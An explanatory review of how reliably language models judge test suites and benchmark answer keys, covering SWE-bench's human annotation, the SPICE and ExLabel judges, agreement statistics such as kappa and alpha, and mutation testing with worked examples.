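# Language models as judges of test suites and benchmark items: how reliable they are and how to check them

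## What is being judged, and what makes a judgement right

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. A test suite is a set of small programs that run a piece of software and check its output. Both can be faulty. For example, a benchmark's answer key may contain a wrong answer, and a test suite may pass a broken program.

Finding such faults by hand is slow and expensive. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) estimated that paying four engineers $75 an hour to spend 20 minutes each per task would cost $100,000 per thousand coding tasks. Its automated alternative cost about $5. Because of this gap, researchers now give much of the checking to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A judge here is a language model, with its prompt and any tools, that rates a test suite or a benchmark item. An item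 is one unit of a benchmark, either a question with its answer key or a coding task with its tests. A judge raises a flag when its verdict is "defective".

### Two small examples

Suppose an online shop charges 5 for delivery, and nothing on orders of 50 or more.

```python
def delivery(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Suppose a function uses `>=` to make delivery free for orders of 50 or more, and charges 5 for delivery otherwise. Its two tests check that an order of 20 costs 5 to deliver and that an order of 80 costs nothing. If someone changes `>=` to `>`, a customer who spends exactly 50 will have to pay for delivery, but both tests will still pass. A judge that reads this function and its tests should answer that the suite would miss an unwanted change, and ideally add that a test at exactly 50 would catch it.

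The two tests run every line of the function, so a coverage tool would report 100%. But coverage only records which lines ran. It doesn't show whether a test would fail if those lines were wrong. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the general problem. A programmer tests the behaviours they had in mind, and the others are correct but untested, so a later change that breaks them passes the suite. The paper cites earlier research in which coverage correlated only weakly with a suite's ability to detect faults, once the researchers controlled for the suite's size. A better check is to make a mutant, which is a copy of the program with one small deliberate change, and see whether any test fails. The version with `>` is a mutant that survives, meaning that both tests still pass.

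The other task concerns benchmark questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SVAMP, a collection of school arithmetic problems. You had 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies, and 28 cookies and 86 candies in all. How many bags of cookies do you have? The answer key gives 2, which is the number of cookies in each bag. The correct answer is 14, the number given at the start of the problem, so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

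### How a coding benchmark grades a solution

In a coding benchmark the answer key is itself a test suite. The best-known example is SWE-bench, released in 2023, which draws its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Someone reports a problem in a text known as an issue. A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed change that contains the repair and usually some new tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how this history becomes a graded task:

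1. The coding agent receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the repair. It sees neither the tests nor the reference fix, the original human-written change that solved the task (often called the gold patch).
2. The agent edits the code.
3. The grading program runs two sets of tests on the result. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference fix is in, so they check that the reported problem has gone. The regression tests, or pass-to-pass tests, pass both before and after the reference fix, so they check that the agent has not broken something else.
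4. The agent solves the task only if every test in both sets passes.

A program can sort the tests into these sets automatically. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) run a project's whole suite with the new tests added, run it again with the reference fix also applied, and compare the results. They keep a task in their collection only if at least one test goes from failing to passing and the results stay the same over three reruns.

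This shows that the tests reject the untouched code and accept one particular repair. It doesn't show whether they would accept other correct changes an agent might make, or reject incorrect ones. SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the pull request modified. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that these files may not cover everything an agent's change can affect.

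### Kinds of defect

A weak test lets wrong or unwanted changes pass, as the delivery tests do, which pushes scores up. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of the harder benchmark SWE-bench Pro, calls suites "low-coverage tests" when they check too little of the requested feature and so let an incomplete fix pass.

An over-strict test lowers scores by failing correct solutions that lack details the task never states. For example, one task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the task description. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a solution that gives the function another name crashes on import, before its behavior is tested.

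Unclear instructions and over-strict tests can be hard to tell apart. In another task from the same audit, the original pull request fixed three issues, the task description covers one of them, and the tests check all three. In February 2026 OpenAI treated this as a fault in the tests, which it called too wide. By July it had renamed the category "underspecified prompts", which makes it a fault in the instructions. Loosening the tests or adding the missing sentences would fix the problem. A judge and a human reviewer can therefore notice the same gap but put it in different categories, and a scoring scheme that compares categories will count a disagreement even though the two hardly disagree. Instructions can also mislead by pointing towards behaviour that the tests reject.

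There is a similar split among questions with answer keys. Some, like the cookie problem, are sound questions with the wrong stored answer, and correcting the key fixes them. Other questions are themselves faulty, so changing the key can't fix them. Vendrow and colleagues cite a problem that begins with ten cattle stalls and then divides new cows among "the twenty stalls". They corrected wrong keys but removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete.

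*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) uses finer categories for the defects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects: unclear question, unclear options, no correct option, several correct options, and wrong key. In one logic question, the key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although they mean the same thing. Fourteen experts rechecked 5,700 questions, and the team used the results to estimate that 6.49% of the whole exam is defective.

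Such errors last because publishers rarely revisit an answer key after release, and later benchmarks copy it. Land and Bikel (2026) found this in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* when they inspected suspicious items by hand. They traced bad labels to three recurring sources: mechanical rules for building the items, mistakes inherited from an older dataset, and questions with no single defensible answer.

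Some kinds of defect are also easier to prove than others. A wrong change that passes a test proves that the test is weak. It is harder to prove that a test is too strict. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) note in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a failing solution may be wrong, or it may be correct and unfairly rejected, and only a reading of the informal task description can decide which. Proving that a suite is adequate is also difficult because no one can try every possible change, so "adequate" always means adequate against the changes someone thought to try.

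### The 2024 annotation of SWE-bench

Most language-model judges of coding tasks imitate a human screening that OpenAI ran in 2024 with the creators of SWE-bench. In that screening, 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Each developer first had to pass a test that OpenAI's engineers had built from 50 carefully labelled tasks. Three developers rated each task separately.

OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* contain the full wording. Annotators judged the issue from its main text alone, without following links or reading the discussion beneath it. Then they studied the reference fix and the tests, and rated whether all reasonable solutions would pass. In paraphrase, the scales were:

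| Label | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear what a solution requires | Accept every possible solution |
| 1 | Some blanks, but one sensible reading | Accept most correct solutions, may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague, unclear what would count as success | Miss some perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand | Too narrow, too broad or aimed at something else |

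Annotators had to give a written reason of at least 100 characters for each of the two ratings. They also estimated the task's difficulty, reported any other major problem and gave their confidence from 1 to 5.

OpenAI kept the most severe of the three labels and discarded any task with a 2 or a 3 on either scale, or with another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks; 61.1% had a severe label for their tests and 38.3% for their issue text. OpenAI selected the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the roughly 540 that remained, taking as many of the long tasks as it could and choosing the rest at random.

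A single severe label out of three was enough to sink a task, and the annotators often disagreed. OpenAI itself thought the filter overzealous, and accepted this as the price of a clean remainder. Anyone who reuses the annotations has to choose a rule for combining them. Oliva and colleagues took the majority label instead of the most severe one, so their "defective" is a narrower category than OpenAI's. (They also write that a moderator settled disagreements, whereas OpenAI's own account mentions only the most-severe-label rule.)

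The wording of the tests question matters more, because it is about whether the tests would reject a valid solution. An annotator who thought the tests were too easy to satisfy had no obvious place to say so except the words "too broad" in the last label and the box for other problems. Yet later papers call this rating "test coverage", which sounds like a measure of weak tests. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) does so and warns that poor coverage lets incorrect solutions pass, but its opening example is an over-strict test that requires the exact text of a warning message. A judge that reproduces these labels well has mainly shown that it can recognise over-strict tests, while its ability to spot weak ones remains almost unmeasured.

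OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after auditing 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It had also found signs that some solutions were in leading models' training data. The benchmark's annotations have stayed useful for longer. *SWE-rebench* (2025) used more than 3,800 examples from them to train a model that predicts the labels, and Badertdinov and colleagues turned the issue-text part of the rubric into a prompt almost word for word.

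### Structured prompts

If a prompt only asks whether a test suite is good, the language model will give an opinion that is hard to compare with others. A structured prompt specifies the inputs, the question, the scale, the evidence the judge must give and the fields of its output.

Aggarwal and Hu print their judge prompt in full. The judge receives the task description, the names of the fail-to-pass tests and the test code. It must imagine competent developers who know the project but have seen neither the tests nor the reference fix, and decide whether every correct fix they write would pass. It scores the tests from 1 (they check what the description states) to 4 (they check how the author happened to write the fix), and the prompt includes an example for each score and rules for choosing between neighbouring scores. To support its score, the judge lists everything the tests require and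 marks each requirement as stated, settled by convention or left open. For each open requirement, it must describe a reasonable fix that would fail or explain why there is none. The output fields are the reasoning, the score, a short explanation and the offending lines of test code.

The two studies differ on whether to show the judge the reference fix. Aggarwal and Hu withhold it, partly so that the judge does not take that one solution as the standard. Oliva and colleagues supply it when they ask about tests, along with a map of the project's code, because they think nobody can rate tests without knowing the surrounding code. Both groups require the judge to give a counter-example, a specific solution that the tests would supposedly reject. This is probably the most useful practice here, because a reviewer can check such a solution much faster than a general complaint. Someone still has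 to run the solution to confirm that the tests reject it.

Aggarwal and Hu tested how much the structure of their instructions helped by cutting them to one paragraph and keeping the same input and output fields. With the short prompt, their pair of judges found 54 of 75 known over-strict tasks instead of 61, and wrongly flagged 4 of 63 sound tasks instead of 2. Repeating the full prompt unchanged altered 6 of the 138 verdicts, so the improvement from the full prompt is real but modest. The detailed scale did more for consistency. Each judge's score from 1 to 4 with the short prompt matched its full-prompt score on only about two thirds of tasks, compared with about 90% when the full prompt ran twice.

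### Measuring a judge against the truth

Scoring a judge requires a reference standard, meaning labels or outcomes treated as the truth, such as human ratings or the results of running code. In a hypothetical example, a decent but not excellent judge reviews 1,000 items, 60 of which are defective.

| | Truly defective | Truly sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 48 | 94 | 142 |
| Judge passes | 12 | 846 | 858 |
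| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that are defective (60 / 1,000 = 6%). Recall is the share of defective items that the judge flags (48 / 60 = 80%). The false-flag rate is the share of sound items that the judge flags (94 / 940 = 10%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are defective (48 / 142 = 34%). These definitions treat a defective item as a "positive". Some papers count sound items as positives instead, and in those papers "recall" is the share of sound items that the judge passes.

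Raw agreement is the share of items on which judge and reference standard match, here (48 + 846) / 1,000 = 89.4%. Much of that would arise by luck, because both call most items sound. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two raters would reach if each flagged items at random at its own rate. Both would flag an item with probability 0.142 × 0.06, and both would pass it with probability 0.858 × 0.94, so they would agree with probability 0.815. This gives κ = (0.894 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815) = 0.43. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

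Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead, and works with any number of raters, even if some have skipped items:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is 106 / 1,000 = 0.106. Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 2,000 (202 "defective", 1,798 "sound") differ, which is 2 × 202 × 1,798 / (2,000 × 1,999) = 0.182. That gives α = 1 − 0.106 / 0.182 = 0.42. Oliva and colleagues treat values below 0.66 as poor and values of 0.80 or more as substantial. They prefer alpha partly because they think it works better than kappa when one class is rare. That advantage is hard to see with two raters and yes-or-no labels, where alpha and kappa differ by about 0.01.

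### The base-rate trap

A judge that passes every item agrees with the truth on all 940 sound items, so its raw agreement is 94%, higher than the 89.4% of the judge that found 48 of the 60 defects. Its recall is zero, and its precision is undefined because it flagged nothing. Chance agreement is also 94%, so kappa is zero, and alpha is slightly negative, at −0.03. Anyone who ranked the two judges by raw agreement alone would choose the one that finds no defects. The 6% defect rate in this example is close to what Gema and colleagues estimated for MMLU.

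Prevalence also distorts precision, kappa and alpha, though less obviously. If the original judge, with the same 80% recall and 10% false-flag rate, reviews 1,000 items of which 300 are defective (roughly the share OpenAI estimated for SWE-bench Pro), it flags 240 defective items and 70 sound ones. Precision rises from 34% to 77% and kappa from 0.43 to 0.69, although the judge has not improved. Unlike these measures, recall and the false-flag rate carry over from one set to another, provided the defects are equally hard to spot in both.

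Many validation sets are built so that about half their items are defective, which makes precision and kappa higher than they would be if defects were rare. Aggarwal and Hu tested their two judges on 206 tasks, 112 of which were over-strict. The judges agreed with each other 91% of the time, and kappa was 0.82 because chance agreement was only about 50%. On a set with 6% defects, 91% agreement could be barely better than chance.

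The share of items a judge flags can differ from the prevalence of defects. In the table above, the judge flags 14.2% of items when 6% are defective, so reporting the flagged share as the defect rate, without correcting for the judge's known errors, would more than double the true figure.

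## Agreement with engineers' labels on test suites

The most direct way to check a judge is to count how often it agrees with engineers who have rated the same tasks. For coding benchmarks, the engineers' ratings usually come from OpenAI's 2024 screening, in which three developers rated each of 1,699 tasks. Those developers often disagreed with one another, which limits what any comparison with their ratings can show.

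### How much engineers disagree

Oliva and colleagues tried to repeat OpenAI's screening by hand before they automated it. Seven software-engineering researchers, each with at least three years of professional experience, spent a week studying OpenAI's labels and settling their guidelines. Over the next seven weeks they rated 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a similar collection, and two people rated each task. This took about 882 hours, and all the raters reported burnout.

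Their agreement stayed poor. They reduced each 0–3 rating to a yes or no, as OpenAI had done, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha every week. It ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for issue texts and from −0.012 to 0.39 for tests, where 0 means agreement at the level of chance. Knowing the project seems to have helped. Agreement on tests was higher in the first week, when many tasks came from a project the group had discussed in depth, and lowest in the fourth, when they reached one they knew little about. OpenAI's annotators also agreed poorly, with an alpha of 0.41 for tests and 0.21 or 0.24 for issue texts (the paper gives both figures).

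The review *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) describes a study in which human evaluators became less accurate as they tired, while the model's performance stayed stable. However, a model with stable performance can still repeat the same mistake on every task.

The counts in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, which sorted OpenAI's 1,699 tasks by whether the annotators agreed, show how the votes fell:

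| Annotators' verdict | Tests | Issue text |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three flagged it | 660 (39%) | 1,049 (62%) |
| Split vote | 718 (42%) | 589 (35%) |
| All three flagged it | 321 (19%) | 61 (4%) |

At least one developer called the issue text seriously unclear in 650 tasks, but all three did so in 61. Two developers picked at random from a task's three would agree on about 72% of the test suites and 77% of the issue texts.

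### How SPICE rates a task

SPICE, the judge that Oliva and colleagues built after this experience, has a separate procedure for each of OpenAI's two ratings.

The clarity procedure uses only the issue's title and description. To write its prompt, the team took 20 issues on which all three of OpenAI's annotators had agreed, five at each level of the scale. They used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to find recurring patterns in the annotators' written reasons, such as missing context or vague language, and turned these into a checklist. They revised the prompt until it worked well on those 20 issues, which they then left out of the evaluation. Simpler prompts, including some with worked examples, had not consistently produced good labels.

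For the tests, SPICE gathers the surrounding code with Aider, an open-source programming assistant:

1. SPICE writes a prompt with the 0–3 scale for tests. The judge must give a reason for its score and, for any score above 0, a counter-example.
2. SPICE tells Aider to load the files that the reference fix and the tests change.
3. Aider adds a short map of the whole project, listing its main classes and functions and how to call them. In a large project it ranks the parts by relevance and keeps what fits. It then sends everything to the judge.
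4. A second, cheaper model reads the judge's answer and extracts the score.

Each procedure runs three times and SPICE takes the majority label, or the median if all three differ. A score of 2 or 3 counts as a flag.

Nearly all of SPICE's $5 per thousand tasks is spent on rating the tests, which takes about 83 seconds per task, compared with 10 for rating the issue text. The $5 figure is uncertain because the paper's numbers conflict. Its text reports a median of 75,000 input tokens (word fragments, the unit of billing) for rating one task's tests, but its cost table assumes 9,486 for both ratings together, and a later passage gives a cost of $0.51 per task, about a hundred times higher. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* ran SPICE's test procedure on Python tasks with newer models for $9 to $33 per thousand. Even at $0.51 per task, SPICE would cost far less than engineers.

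### What SPICE's accuracy means

The evaluation used 110 of OpenAI's annotated tasks, up to ten from each of 12 projects, with the majority vote of the three annotators as the reference standard. Raw agreement was as follows:

| Model inside SPICE | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.3% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.2% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 79.6% | 68.5% |
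| DeepSeek 32B, run locally | 76.8% | 43.2% |

The model that did best at rating issue texts did worst at rating tests. Oliva and colleagues suggest that tests are harder to rate because the judge has to reason over much more context.

They report neither recall nor the share of defective tasks, so the base-rate trap applies. The vote counts above and the alpha values give a rough estimate of that share. On a split vote, two of the three annotators picked at random disagree two thirds of the time, so observed disagreement about tests is 718 / 1,699 × 2/3 = 0.28. An alpha of 0.41 then implies an expected disagreement of 0.28 / 0.59 = 0.48, which means that about 39% of all individual ratings were flags. To produce that percentage, roughly 330 of the 718 split votes must have gone against the tests. With the 321 unanimous flags included, a majority flagged about 38% of the test suites. The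 same calculation gives 12 to 14% for issue texts.

A judge that passed everything would therefore score about 62% on tests and 86 to 88% on issue texts, assuming the 110 tasks resemble the full set. SPICE's best results were 68.5% on tests and 87.3% on issue texts. With only 110 tasks, the margin of error on the 68.5% is about 9 points either way, so neither result is clearly better than passing everything.

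Noisy labels also lower the best score a judge can reach. Suppose every test suite is either sound or defective, and each engineer independently labels it correctly with the same probability *q*. Three engineers then agree with probability *q*³ + (1 − *q*)³. They agreed on 58% of test suites, which gives *q* = 0.83. Their majority label is correct with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³, or about 92%, so a judge that never erred would score only about 92%. A fourth engineer would match the majority about 78% of the time. Under these assumptions, label noise accounts for about 8 of the 31.5 points SPICE lost on tests, and most of the rest are SPICE's own errors.

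The model overstates the annotators' accuracy, however, because engineers also make the same mistakes as one another. If their errors were independent, fewer than 1% of the suites that all three passed would be defective. All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had passed all three annotators, yet OpenAI found faulty tests in 75 of the 138 tasks it audited in 2026, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. That is at least 15% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 tasks have no faults. A judge that correctly identified these faults would be marked wrong when scored against the annotators' labels.

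Oliva and colleagues therefore also checked SPICE's labels directly. Four of their own raters reviewed 48 tasks, with two people on each and a third to settle disagreements. They accepted 93.5% of the clarity labels but only 60% of the test labels. The raters saw SPICE's label and reasoning before they answered, which probably made them more likely to agree, so the 60% may be too high. SPICE seems to have erred mostly by flagging too many tests, sometimes marking simple, valid ones as inadequate. The team recommends human review of SPICE's test labels.

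SPICE's explanations resemble the annotators', with a median similarity in meaning of 0.74 for tests, where 1 is the highest score. This is weak evidence of sound reasoning, because two texts about the same bug will resemble each other even if they reach opposite verdicts, and the study doesn't compare these scores with those for mismatched pairs.

### ExLabel and its bank of lessons

SPICE applies the same instructions to every task. ExLabel, the judge that *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* introduces, learns from tasks that people have already labelled. For each one it goes through the following steps:

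1. A language model summarises the task in general terms: what type of problem it is, what causes it and what the tests check.
2. ExLabel searches its bank of earlier lessons for similar cases, by shared words and by similarity of meaning. It takes the ten closest and has the model pick the three most useful.
3. With these three lessons in view, the model predicts the label and gives its reasons.
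4. The model then sees the human label and notes, compares them with its own answer and writes a new lesson. This has a general understanding of the case, principles that worked and, if the prediction was wrong, the mistake.
5. The model adds the lesson to the bank, and can also revise or delete old ones.

On a new task, ExLabel carries out only the first three steps.

The team tested it on SWE-TQ, a dataset they built from two sets of human labels. The Python labels come from OpenAI's annotations, and the multilingual labels come from Multi-SWE-bench, where two annotators rated each of 2,456 tasks in seven other languages. The team kept only tasks on which all the annotators agreed, and two team members then removed labels they thought broke OpenAI's rules. For test suites, the team used the most recent fifth of the tasks as the test set and gave ExLabel the rest as training cases. The Python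 test set has 56 defective and 109 sound suites.

The study compared ExLabel with five alternatives, each using the same three models. Plain prompting gives the model the task and nothing else. "Similar cases" adds the three most similar labelled tasks. Codex and Claude Code are general coding agents, from OpenAI and Anthropic, that explore the project on their own. The main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall:

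F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 on the Python test suites, with recall and the false-flag rate in brackets, all in percent:

| Judge | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 10 (5, 1) | 13 (7, 0) | 13 (7, 3) |
| Similar cases | 67 (52, 2) | 32 (20, 2) | 21 (13, 4) |
| Codex | 10 (5, 1) | 17 (11, 8) | 44 (30, 5) |
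| Claude Code | 0 (0, 0) | 9 (5, 6) | 31 (20, 5) |
| SPICE | 71 (82, 25) | 38 (27, 8) | 76 (89, 24) |
| ExLabel | 77 (70, 6) | 73 (75, 16) | 79 (93, 21) |

With plain prompting, the judges found only 3 or 4 of the 56 defective suites. A judge that flagged every suite without reading it would have an F1 of 51. SPICE found most of the defective suites with two of the three models, but wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound ones. With the third model, it flagged far fewer suites and found 15 of the 56 defective ones.

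The paper's opening example shows how the judges missed defects. It is a Django task whose tests require the exact text of a warning that the task description doesn't state. With plain prompting, the judge treated the tests' match with the reference fix as a sign that they were good. This looks like agreement bias, the tendency to accept what one is shown as correct. Codex and Claude Code found other tests in the project that check exact messages and concluded that the wording was intended. They were right about the project's conventions, but an agent that sees only the task description can't guess the wording. ExLabel retrieved a lesson against tests that reject reasonable alternatives and flagged the suite.

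ExLabel's average F1 is 24% higher than SPICE's, but most of that lead comes from SPICE's much lower score with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-5.6 Luna, ExLabel found 52 defects and raised 23 false flags, while SPICE found 50 and raised 26. These results are too close to show which is better. Among the models with which SPICE did well, ExLabel's advantage is clearest with Qwen3.8-27B, where it found seven fewer defects than SPICE but raised 20 fewer false flags.

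ExLabel and SPICE did worse on the multilingual test suites, of which 18% were defective. ExLabel's F1 fell to between 35 and 40, and SPICE's to between 27 and 36. Flagging every suite would have scored 30. Plain prompting improved with all three models, to between 20 and 34, but still found at most 27% of the defective suites. The lower share of defective suites explains part of ExLabel's fall, because it reduces precision, but recall fell too. ExLabel found 31% of the defective suites with two of the models. With the third, it found 60% but also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound suites. The study doesn't separate the possible causes, which include the languages, the different annotators and the smaller number of votes behind each label.

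The same experiments cast doubt on SPICE's clarity ratings, which its developers considered reliable. With GPT-5.6 Luna, SPICE flagged all 18 unclear issue texts in the Python test set but also 81 of the 282 clear ones, so more than four in five of its flags were wrong.

### How filtering and cleaning affect the scores

The Python data on test suites includes only tasks that engineers labeled unanimously, which excludes 42% of OpenAI's tasks. The tasks engineers disagreed on are presumably the hardest to judge, so the scores describe performance on fairly clear cases. Aggarwal and Hu also use unanimous labels for part of their validation set. A new benchmark will include contested cases too, so a judge will probably make more errors on it.

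During cleaning, the team removed 148 suites that all three annotators had passed but whose tests require an exact error message not given in the task. These made up 22% of all the suites that the annotators had unanimously passed. The team had good reason to think the labels were wrong, but deleted the tasks instead of relabelling them because new labels would contradict the annotators' notes, and new notes would introduce the team's own opinions.

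But the deletions also removed the cases that contradicted a simple rule, which is to flag any suite whose tests demand an unstated error message. A judge can learn this rule from the cleaned training cases and then never encounter an exception in the test set. About 31 of the deleted suites would have been in the Python test set. If they had stayed there as "sound" and ExLabel with GPT-5.6 Luna had flagged them all, its false-flag rate would have risen from 21% to 39% and its F1 would have dropped from 79 to 64. SPICE's scores would also have worsened if it had flagged them. If the team had relabelled these suites as defective instead, ExLabel would probably have scored even better. Its score therefore depends heavily on how one treats a single kind of fault, which the annotators labelled inconsistently.

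Other results also suggest that much of the improvement comes from a few general rules. About 400 labelled cases, a fifth of the training data, raised F1 on Python tests by 67 points, and the remaining cases brought no clear further gain. When the team removed the lessons' lists of successes and mistakes and kept only the general understanding, F1 fell from 79 to 72. A few hundred labelled examples may therefore be enough to teach a judge the standard that a group of annotators applies, but these results don't show that the judge would find kinds of fault that those annotators overlooked.

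### Training agents on filtered tasks

Another way to test a filter is to see whether the tasks it keeps are more useful for training. The ExLabel team took 5,000 tasks from SWE-rebench, an automatically collected set, and removed those that each judge flagged for unclear text or inadequate tests. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, on successful solutions to the remaining tasks and measured how many SWE-bench Verified problems it solved.

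| Filter | Tasks removed | Training solutions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,309 | 54.4% |
| Plain prompting | 2,140 | 1,424 | 51.0% |
| Similar cases | 2,248 | 1,390 | 57.8% |
| SPICE | 4,124 | 582 | 57.6% |
| ExLabel | 3,276 | 1,087 | 66.2% |

ExLabel's filter improved the result by almost 12 points with fewer than half the solutions. This is the best evidence in its favour, because the outcome doesn't depend on agreement with the annotators on any particular task. But the filter used both ratings together, so the gain may owe as much to clearer issue texts as to better tests. The table also doesn't include a random selection of about 1,000 solutions, which would show how much the choice of tasks mattered. ExLabel's lessons came partly from OpenAI's annotations of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so the filter may have favoured training tasks that resemble those in the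 final evaluation.

Flag rates on SWE-TQ were a poor predictor of how many tasks would be removed from new data. Plain prompting with GPT-5.6 Luna flagged about 4% of the Python test suites and 9% of the Python issue texts in SWE-TQ, but it removed 43% of the SWE-rebench tasks. Either the SWE-rebench tasks are much worse, or the model flags many more of the contested tasks, which SWE-TQ leaves out.

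### A filter tuned to flag rarely

Badertdinov and colleagues also used OpenAI's annotations to calibrate a filter, but with the opposite priority. They were collecting training tasks at scale for SWE-rebench V2 and wanted to avoid discarding good ones, so they chose their prompt for its precision. They tested several prompts for judging issue texts, counting a text as defective if any of the three annotators had flagged it:

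| Prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rubric | 75% | 24% |
| Rubric with extra advice | 66% | 40% |
| Rubric, with the reference fix and tests shown | 83% | 10% |
| SPICE's clarity prompt | 59% | 34% |

They picked the third prompt, which would catch about 65 of the 650 defective issue texts in OpenAI's data and wrongly flag about 13 of the others. Showing the judge the fix and the tests reduced recall from 24% to 10%, perhaps because a vague issue text seems clear to someone who already knows the answer. OpenAI avoided this problem by having its annotators rate the issue text before they studied the fix.

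The low recall is partly due to the reference standard. By the estimate above, roughly two thirds of the 650 texts were flagged by only one of the three annotators, so a judge that always sided with the majority would reach a recall of only about a third.

In the final pipeline, three different models rate each issue text, and Badertdinov and colleagues write that they keep a task only if all three find it clear. Under that rule, one objection is enough to remove a task, which should raise recall. In their comparison, however, "consensus" lowered recall from 22% to 6%, as would happen if a task were removed only when all three models objected. It is unclear from the published account which rule they applied. The filter removed about a fifth of the tasks that reached it, reducing the number from 41,349 to 33,049.

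SWE-rebench V2 uses a model to attach warning labels to tasks, for example where the tests expect a name that the description doesn't give, and lets users decide whether to exclude those tasks instead of filtering them out. The team checked the labels against coding agents' results instead of human ratings. Given three attempts, Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of a sample of tasks without warnings and 4% of a sample with them. The two samples had similar languages and sizes of change, so the labels do identify tasks on which agents fail. But some of those tasks may just be harder, with nothing wrong in their tests.

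### Judging whether tests cover the requirements

All these studies mainly concern over-strict tests, because OpenAI asked its annotators about those. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (Huang, Chew and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring whether a judge can spot weak tests. The study used 100 written requirements for a billing system and a test script for each, in Gherkin, a format that describes tests in structured English. Three senior quality engineers scored how completely each script covered its requirement, from 0 to 100. Their rubric gave 40% of the weight to the range of scenarios, 30% to the stated acceptance criteria, 20% to concerns specific to the type of web request and 10% to the quality of the checks. The judges received the same rubric.

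GPT-4o mini came closest to the engineers, with an average error of 6.1 points at a cost of about $1 per thousand scripts. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had an error of 6.2 points and cost 78 times as much. More reasoning made some smaller models less accurate. GPT-5 Nano's error rose from 9.7 points at low effort to 17.0 at high effort. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, were off by 14 to 19 points.

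An error of 6 points is hard to interpret without knowing how much the engineers' scores varied. GPT-4.1 wrote all 100 scripts through a single pipeline, so they may well be of similar quality. If most scores lay between 80 and 95, a judge could answer 88 every time and do about as well. Huang and colleagues don't compare their judge with a constant score like this, and they don't report how closely the three engineers agreed. An average error also doesn't show whether a judge can pick out the few scripts with serious gaps. No one ran the scripts against faulty software to see which faults they would miss.

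## Running faulty code against tests rated as adequate

To call a test suite adequate is to predict that its tests would catch an unwanted change, so a single wrong program that passes all of them refutes the claim. Running faulty code is therefore a stronger check than comparing the judge's ratings with engineers' labels, because engineers and judges can overlook the same gap. However, it cannot confirm that a suite is adequate.

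### Mutants and the mutation score

Mutation testing makes this check systematic. A tool generates many mutants, for example by swapping `+` for `-` or replacing a condition with `False`, and runs the suite on each. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite catches (testers usually say "kills"):

mutation score = mutants caught / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant has different code but behaves like the original on every input. No test can catch it, so even a perfect suite would score below 100% if equivalent mutants were counted. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 4% to 39% of mutants are equivalent. They can't all be found automatically, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike.

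As an example, suppose a library charges 2 for each day a book is late, up to a maximum of 20.

```python
def late_fee(days):
    fee = days * 2
    if fee > 20:
        fee = 20
    return fee
```

Three tests check that a function charges 0 for 0 days, 4 for 2 days and 20 for 30 days. A hypothetical judge reads the function and the tests, and predicts whether the tests would catch each of five mutants of the function. Someone then runs the tests on each mutant.

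| Mutant | Judge's prediction | Result of the run |
|---|---|---|
| `days * 2` becomes `days + 2` | Caught | Caught, by the 0-day test only |
| `fee > 20` becomes `fee < 20` | Caught | Caught, by all three tests |
| `fee = 20` becomes `fee = 0` | Caught | Caught, by the 30-day test only |
| `fee > 20` becomes `fee > 25` | Caught | Survives |
| `fee > 20` becomes `fee >= 20` | Survives | Survives |

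The judge was right about four of the five mutants, but its only warning was a false alarm. It concerned the last mutant, which is equivalent to the original code because it only sets a fee of exactly 20 to 20. If the judge recommended a new test at 10 days, that test would not close any gap. The fourth mutant, which charges 22 for a book that is 11 days late, reveals the only real gap in the tests. The judge missed it, perhaps because the 30-day test seems to cover the maximum fee.

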